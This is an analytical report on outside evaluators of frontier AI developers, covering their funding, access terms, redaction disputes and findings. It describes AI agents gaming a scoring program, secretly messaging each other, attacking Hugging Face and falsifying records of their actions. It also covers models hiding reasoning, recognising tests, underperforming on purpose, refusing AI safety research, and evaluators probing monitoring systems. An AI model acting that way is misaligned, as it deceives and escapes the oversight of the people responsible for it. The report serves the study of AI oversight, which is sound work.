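Some of these donors have ties to developers. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also invested in that round. METR's ban on gifts from employees of frontier developers does not cover investors. This is a much weaker tie than a fee, because no single donor can decide whether METR survives, and Tallinn has spent years funding people who warn about AI. But a donor who owns shares in a developer still has a financial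 interest in how its models fare in evaluations.

Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. Apollo Research began on grants, including one of about $2.2 million described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. At the end of 2024, a year before it published these norms, it was still looking for donors who would regularly give at least $1 million, and said that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time (Apollo Research, 2024).

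These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest but not the one in the opening example, because a client can still decline to hire Apollo Research again. Apollo is also changing from a nonprofit into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. That should make it easier to raise money from investors, who will want Apollo to keep its customers.

Transluce takes no fee for its pilot at OpenAI, but Goodfire's interests are more complicated. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in 2025, so it owns part of a company that is now working inside its rival OpenAI. Mowshowitz describes a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, or at least expects to be worth more later. But an evaluator whose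 client might buy it has far more at stake than a fee, since even a 1% chance of a $5 billion sale is worth $50 million to its owners.

| Evaluator | Fees from developers | Other ties to developers | Other income |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses them | Access and free model use | Donations; small EU contract |
| Apollo Research | Asks for the market rate | Access | Grants |
| Transluce | None for the OpenAI pilot | Access; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Donations |
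| Goodfire | Sells its services | Access; Anthropic investment; reported OpenAI interest in buying it | Other investors and customers |
| Accenture | Anthropic pays it directly | Access; joint business group with Anthropic | Consulting |

People also move between evaluators and developers. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and says METR competes with developers for staff. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, previously worked at Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute.

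*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated gave those companies inflated ratings before leaving, but not the other companies they covered. An AI evaluator can reduce the same risk by making staff wait before they join a developer they have assessed. A long wait would be expensive in a field where a year's salary can reach several hundred thousand dollars, and it might discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

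### Access as a kind of payment

Refusing fees doesn't remove the incentive to please a developer. Imagine a nonprofit that accepts no money from developers and raises $20 million a year from donors, who support it largely because it gets to study unreleased models. If a leading developer shut it out, it might lose a quarter of its donations, or $5 million a year. Over the same five years, and with the same 40% chance of exclusion, an unfavorable report would carry an expected loss of $10 million, equal to the paid auditor's.

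Donors might give more to an evaluator that a developer had punished for honesty. But they can't replace access to the developer's models, which many evaluators care about more than the money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that true independence was "not just a matter of not getting paid", because an auditor also has to worry about what will happen after an unfavourable report.

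*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) says an independent evaluator needs freedom from the developer's influence, the means to run and repeat its tests, and the ability to keep working over time. It counts a philanthropic grant as something the evaluator controls, but free credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. It also draws on Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who rely on the industry's computers and models feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them.

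Adan and colleagues applied these ideas to 12 African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding or access to models were at most partly independent. This follows partly from the definition, since the researchers counted being able to continue without a provider's approval as part of independence. The result doesn't show that any team changed its findings.

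METR's experience with Anthropic is mildly encouraging. In May 2026 METR criticised part of one of Anthropic's risk reports, and by October six METR researchers had employee-level access at Anthropic. But Anthropic had just publicly promised to admit evaluators, and would have looked bad if it had excluded its best-known critic. Less famous evaluators don't have that protection, and outsiders can't tell how many criticisms an evaluator decided not to make.

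Short contracts make the problem worse. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, so both will write up their findings before they know whether OpenAI will renew their contracts. A developer could instead promise several years of access and end it early only for something like a security breach. If that cut the chance of exclusion after a bad report from 40% to 5%, the amount at stake in the example would fall from $10 million to $1.25 million. The evaluator would still have to think about renewal, but not with every report.

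## How much evaluators may see and publish

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI gives Transluce staff access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but forbids them to publish results about any such model. If they found a serious fault in one, the public might never hear about it.

### What each kind of access can establish

Evaluators with the least access can only send questions to a finished model and read its answers. That is enough to show that a model will do something harmful, because one example proves it. It is a poor way to show that the model won't. If an evaluator runs n independent tests and sees no failures, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate, p, comes from

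(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which works out at about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the evaluator can say that the model probably fails less than 0.1% of the time. A model that handles a million tasks a day could still fail nearly 1,000 times a day. Even this limit assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better because it recognises them.

An evaluator that can also examine a model's internal workings has some chance of noticing when the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found internal signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and when its researchers suppressed them, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. An evaluator that can train the model further can check whether it scored low on a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because it performed below its ability. These methods are still unreliable, and an internal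 pattern that accompanies deception in one set of examples may not appear in another.

Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. It wants third parties to carry out "training-run assessments". The assessors would look at checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), records of the model's attempts at practice tasks, the tasks and scores, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

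Suppose an early checkpoint cheats openly on 5% of its tasks. The developer then penalises any cheating that its monitor catches, and the finished model never cheats when tested. Training may have taught the model to be honest or to cheat only where the monitor can't detect it, and the model would pass the final tests either way. With the training records, an evaluator could check whether cheating also fell on tasks that the monitor didn't cover. OpenAI researchers reported a case of hidden cheating in 2025. When they penalised a model for mentioning cheating in its written reasoning, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

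Apollo intends to do these assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading developers to allow them. The argument is still good, but it shows only that the records contain useful evidence. An outside team might not find it, because the records of a large training run are far too long for people to read in full.

Employees can tell an evaluator which records are worth reading and which test results they distrust. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that they "help you find your blind spots". She also thought evaluators needed access to Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other. Old messages have an advantage over interviews because people wrote them before they knew an evaluator would be reading.

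METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic shows how much internal information can change a conclusion. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. METR also had scores for unreleased models, which made that argument very hard to defend. It interviewed staff and used informal Slack polls too. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. These estimates are weak evidence by themselves, and METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, but this time it could compare the answers with benchmark scores.

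### What each assurance level can rule out

The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 depend largely on access.

A level 1 auditor, who works mainly from what the company supplies, can rule out some mistakes in the company's reasoning but not omissions. A level 2 auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. It is more likely to notice, for example, that a safety claim is true of the model on sale but false of the one staff use internally.

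Auditors would take still less for granted at level 3, and they could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4. Brundage and colleagues think neither level is feasible yet. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

If a developer deleted the worst entries from a log before handing it over, a level 1 auditor would probably accept the log. A level 2 auditor might notice that it didn't match other records or what staff remembered. To rule out the deletion, an auditor would need proof that the log was complete, such as a copy that the developer couldn't alter. METR acknowledged this weakness after reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025. It had assumed that Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and it did not think its methods would withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

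### From the pledges to the terms

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee level" access. It remained unclear what the evaluators could publish.

A month later Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. Someone familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For instance, a new training method might explain both why a model is better than its rivals and why it has begun to hide its reasoning.

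Also in October, OpenAI dismissed the three employees it accused of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them blamed their dismissal on their contact with outside evaluators. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which largely retells NPR's reporting, describes one of the three, Tomek Korbak, as the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders can't tell which side is right without knowing what the employees shared. Both could be at least partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator something it needs.

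On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the company had recently become more flexible. OpenAI announced its own terms on 16 November, in the same week that California sued the company over what the state called a "loss of control" of its models. In ITPro's opinion, political pressure had forced OpenAI to act.

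### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is creating three levels of access:

- **First tier.** The evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, though Anthropic has said it will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after its current review.
- **Second tier.** The evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluator can challenge them publicly.
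- **Third tier.** The evaluator has access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as in the second tier. METR was the only evaluator in this tier when Anthropic announced the system.

The approval rule makes first-tier reports hard to interpret. If Anthropic commissioned ten narrow reviews and published only the seven it liked, each could be accurate and the public would still be misled. Anthropic could fix this by announcing every review when it begins, so that people would notice if a report was never published.

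Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The researchers cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's permission.

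Reuters reports that Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage and come with narrower access and publication rights. These include its partnership with Accenture, which Anthropic pays, so Accenture is currently less free to publish than the unpaid evaluator.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that six people are too few for the job. Based on security audits of large organisations, he told Global Security Mag that they would find real problems in the areas they had time to examine and know little about the rest. He wanted Anthropic to add embedded evaluators as its models became more capable. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, was much more enthusiastic and called the access "exactly the type of oversight" people had been asking for.

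Krell is right about the volume of material. If each of the six read 30 pages an hour for four hours a day, together they would read 720 pages. If a company produced 10,000 relevant pages a day, they would leave 93% unread. AI agents can read the rest, but Mother Jones reports that the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in found their agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Employees who point evaluators to the hundred most relevant pages could therefore be more useful than access to a million more pages.

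### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI negotiated different terms with each of its four assessors. Apollo's team will examine four claims in two stages:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
2. Strong tests do not provoke models into subverting them.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The second and third claims partly depend on the fourth. If a model can plan to get round a safeguard without leaving a trace in its reasoning, the lack of recorded attempts proves much less. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers who can explain them. This is close to the training-run assessment Apollo has been recommending.

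METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only on that run and with the access OpenAI agrees to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had also agreed in principle to do a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

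Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and cheating. It can read the models' raw reasoning and request more access during the project. It will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce expects a broader assessment to follow in early 2027. Goodfire, whose work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, plans to publish some of what it learns.

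The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Systems | Roughly those open to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, records of past runs |
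| Staff | Employees encouraged to talk as they would to colleagues | Approved employees; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI | Approved researchers |
| Who sets the questions | METR, on risks, incidents and practices | Four claims agreed in advance | Transluce, within a review of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
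| Veto over findings | None | None on grounds that a finding is unfavourable | Editorial control for Transluce, but no results about internal-only models |
| What employees say | Subject to redaction | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Covered by OpenAI's protocol on employee discussions |
| Conflicts and job moves | Anthropic says evaluators should not own its shares | Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods | Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods |

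A cooling-off period is a wait before someone moves between an evaluator and a developer. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include these periods. Brundage and colleagues want them to apply in both directions, because someone who has just left a developer may be reluctant to criticise former colleagues.

### The dispute over "employee-like" access

OpenAI's critics say the pilot breaks Altman's promise. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with colleagues on an approved list. Korbak objected that OpenAI was treating the assessors as contractors hired for specific tasks.

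OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, called the access deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

Ahmad's description may be accurate, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because an assessor can have deep access to one training run and none to most of the company. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors and thought their projects valuable, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. He also noticed that OpenAI linked the pilot to the less demanding White House accord and did not mention the September pledge.

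OpenAI could argue that "employee-level" was always vague. Large companies don't let every employee read everything, and an engineer on ChatGPT's billing system may know less about training than Apollo soon will. Anthropic avoided this problem by comparing METR's access with that of a specific group of employees, its risk assessment teams. If OpenAI did the same, people could check whether the access matched.

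### When OpenAI won't confirm what an employee says

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells someone from Apollo that the company switched off one of its monitors for two weeks during training because it raised too many false alarms. This would matter for Apollo's third claim, because some attempts at subversion in those weeks would have gone unnoticed.

Apollo's options depend partly on how the conversation began. If the engineer is on OpenAI's approved list, Apollo and the engineer can talk freely. If an engineer who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. An engineer worried about the company's reaction may then decide to say nothing.

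If the conversation does take place, Apollo cannot publish a finding that rests on it unless OpenAI formally attests that the information is correct or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI attests, Apollo can report that the monitor was off. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for a two-week gap in the monitoring records and report any gap it finds. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, such as how the monitor works, but can't ask for a redaction simply because the finding is embarrassing.

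The difficult case is when OpenAI declines to give an attestation and Apollo cannot access the relevant records. Apollo can then say that OpenAI declined, and explain how this limits its conclusions. It might write that it could not confirm that monitoring was continuous throughout training. Readers would learn that something was missing, but probably not that an engineer had described a two-week gap.

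They also couldn't safely treat the refusal as an admission. If half of such remarks are true, and a secretive developer confirms one in five of the true ones and none of the false ones, then out of 100 remarks it would decline to confirm 40 that are true and 50 that are false. A remark it declined to confirm would therefore have a 44% chance of being true. If a more candid developer confirmed nine in ten of the true remarks and none of the false ones, the chance would be 9%. A refusal is weak evidence against the remark in the first case and much stronger evidence against it in the second.

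The rule's purpose is reasonable, because employees can be mistaken and an evaluator that published rumours would deserve little trust. But a request for attestation can expose the source. If only three people knew about the monitor, OpenAI could easily guess who had talked. Apollo could protect the engineer by asking for a statement about all the monitors at once, or by looking for the gap in the records first. METR's proposal for private interviews would also help, although an interview is of limited use if the evaluator can't publish anything based on it.

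### Redactions in practice

The best evidence about redactions comes from two documents that METR published on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

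Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this study, which is a much broader power than its October terms give it over METR's embedded team. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described the study, which began on 12 August, as separate from the embedded-evaluator programme, so the heavy redactions don't show how the newer terms will work.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. This is a good reason to withhold a new training technique, but a weaker one to withhold evidence about whether progress will soon slow down, unless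 that evidence would reveal the same techniques. Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted that kind of evidence too.

An evaluator can be useful even when it can't publish the evidence. METR read both the public and the private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. A public reader had little chance of noticing this difference. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe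 from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's earlier experience shows that an evaluator may hold back without being told to. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in METR's May risk report on four developers. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, but did not ask them to approve the whole report. But METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It let participants drop out without a public announcement and contested relatively few redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid enough nor relevant enough to its main assessment. Most careful writers would cut such claims, but one with no relationship to protect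 might not have looked so hard for weaknesses in them.

Someone who reads the full report in confidence could check redacted evidence on the public's behalf. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear disputes about access and redactions, and because it oversees OpenAI's safety decisions, it can act on findings that the public can't see. However, it is part of the organisation being assessed, so a second evaluator or a government body would be a more convincing judge of whether a redaction was necessary.

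### Minimum conditions for an evaluation

Evaluators have begun to write down the terms they think any developer should accept. AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and openness. A developer can refuse to meet them, but an evaluator that uses the standard has to show readers where the arrangement fell short. Transluce will use AEF-1 to report on its pilot.

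Apollo Research's own principles also restrict the evaluator. Apollo shares sensitive information with as few of its staff as practical and refuses work that would lead to its results being misrepresented. METR's proposal deals more with what the developer owes the evaluator, such as private interviews and prompt publication. The two approaches complement each other because a developer has less reason to restrict an evaluator that can keep secrets. But when only two of an evaluator's staff know about a problem, fewer people can spot a mistake in their reasoning.

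Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. If OpenAI can negotiate separately with four evaluators, one that insists on speaking to staff may lose its place to one that doesn't. Under standard terms, evaluators would have to compete on the quality of their work. Brundage and colleagues would still let companies correct factual errors before publication, but not influence the conclusions. They also want evaluators to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. A finding about a model's behaviour in December may be wrong by February if the developer has trained the model further.

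A Canadian government post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, argues that developers, outside evaluators and public agencies should follow some of the same reporting principles, despite their different interests, so that people can compare their results.

### Researchers without an invitation

Most people who study AI models have no agreement with the developer. They use ordinary accounts, and developers' terms of service usually forbid trying to get round safeguards, which safety researchers often need to do. The developer can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

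In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises to good-faith researchers. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits by the developer if they followed rules on disclosing their findings. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a developer that has promised not to sue could still stop a study by suspending the researcher's account.

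American law only partly protects outside evaluators. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias or bad medical advice. In 2024 the government declined to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because the obstacles researchers described, such as losing their accounts, did not come from that ban.

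A safe harbour also needs limits. If a researcher's experiment with an AI agent damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital should still be able to claim compensation. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend targeted protection only for people who follow established good practice, and only if victims still have someone to hold liable. A developer could, for example, require researchers to stay out of other people's systems and to report a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. The developer shouldn't be able to extend that private period forever, because that would give it the same control over publication that evaluators spent the autumn negotiating to remove.

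## What outside evaluators have found, missed and caused

In the summer of 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether training had put any pressure on the written reasoning of its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic answered that the pressure was negligible. METR asked for details, and when Anthropic looked further, it found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the safety report that METR was reviewing.

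The mistake mattered because a model trained under such pressure may learn to keep bad intentions out of the reasoning its developer reads. This is one of the clearest cases of an outsider's question changing a developer's safety claim.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that would help bring about a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full report, an internal review of it and unpublished test data. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, such as that nobody had seen the model do badly on purpose during training. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers. Anthropic called for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one employee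 by the time it published.

An early version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might have learned to misbehave by something like instinct, without reasoning about it in writing, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this.

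METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's risk assessments, including these:

| Published | Subject | Did METR accept the conclusion? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes | The model might misbehave without reasoning about it in writing |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Yes | The model may have recognised tests, and Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of its abilities |
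| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Yes, but because of other evidence | Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Yes on catastrophe, but not fully on the warning threshold | Anthropic's models may already have crossed the threshold |

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, METR said it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims: that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR pointed to minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed.

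Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. It disclosed that an automated check for bad incentives in the model's training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them. It also said that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained mistakes nobody had caught.

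METR was harsher in May, writing that if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed because its own later tests, and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a whole field, suggested that the model couldn't do so. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Anthropic planned changes, but METR still thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion in the updated version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

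One of METR's criticisms in May was that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. This soon became the main question. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and invited METR to investigate. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that after 11 weeks METR estimated the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times, and thought that about 80% of it came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

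Anthropic's position also changed. It said in its stock market listing documents, filed the same week METR published, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already met it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in this study. METR's work may not have caused the change, since Anthropic had its own data on the pace of research.

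In all the reviews in the table, METR accepted Anthropic's view of the overall risk. The simplest explanation is that the risk was low, but METR also said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A review after release can improve the developer's reasoning, but it can't affect the decision to release.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of at least one review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the reviewers had called the risk high.

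### Four developers at once

In early 2026 METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of them would keep running without any human knowing. METR limited the assessment to the four weeks from 16 February. It used the companies' most capable internal models and unpublished information about how staff used them.

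The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), this applied to all four companies. But the models were still "comically bad" at important parts of the process, so they couldn't yet do meaningful damage.

Anthropic had already listed rogue deployment among the dangers it was assessing. METR added an assessment that covered four competitors at once, which none of them could have made of the others.

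METR's method relied partly on tests of whether models have harmful intentions. Redwood Research argues that these tests are less reliable than developers claim, partly because models probably recognise some of them. METR was less certain about these tests than the developers were, but broadly agreed that they were reliable. If Redwood is right, METR and the developers may be making the same mistake, and refusing developers' money does not prevent this.

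METR has also attacked developers' defences. It reports that in March one of its employees spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee published the results of a similar three-week test at OpenAI. The testers found several new vulnerabilities at each company. This is some of the best evidence that outsiders notice things insiders miss, because both companies had strong reasons to find the weaknesses themselves, yet one or two visitors found more within a month.

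### Six days at OpenAI

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood learned during six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed.

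The investigation's scope kept the team from assessing OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI later said in a public talk that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and had continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, neither of which the investigation covered.

The day before the agreement, METR had published its view of what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, this included running the models involved, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. The OpenAI team got many of the records and spoke to nine researchers, but could not run the main model or search its training data.

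OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts of agents' work, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board.

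The additional visits also let the team correct a mistake. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", which appeared repeatedly in the messages, was a project stage. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually for an agent that had directed hundreds of others. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published a much poorer account.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because no human could have read all the records. If each transcript was two million tokens long, or roughly 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 65 working years to read 1,300 transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

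Redwood Research, which also published the report, says the agents made mistakes that the team failed to notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The team never caught it lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study". That is fair, and the investigators said much the same. But the main findings rest on more than the AI agents' opinions, because the investigators could count messages in the records, trace them to the agents that wrote them and read the most important passages themselves.

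The evaluators established that the agents knew attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and wanted to trick the program that scored them. They wrongly believed that this program would examine how they had reached their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring program. The agents also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. The evaluators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts and couldn't rule out having missed larger ones.

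The timeline also reflects badly on OpenAI. Agents had gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June and were already leaving each other messages there. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI replaced the system and approved new experiments on 7 July, but the agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

OpenAI limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version contained more than 100. The investigators admitted that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders after an incident had affected some of their wording and redactions. They stood by their conclusions, but the report's tone is probably slightly kinder to OpenAI than the evidence required.

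### State institutes and rival developers

Government institutes have found faults that developers say they fixed. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said that work with the two institutes led it to redesign part of its safeguards. But these accounts come from the developers, who can choose which findings to mention.

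In December 2025 the British institute published broader results, reporting that it had found ways to defeat the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its experts needed rose from about ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later, which is evidence that safeguards can improve quickly. The institute did not name the models, so customers couldn't use the results to choose the safer one.

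Earlier Claude models had sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, and the British institute had encountered this especially often in its tests. In its early 2026 report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic said the new model refused much less often. METR initially objected that the company hadn't explained why, but dropped the objection after Anthropic explained privately. The public didn't learn what the explanation was.

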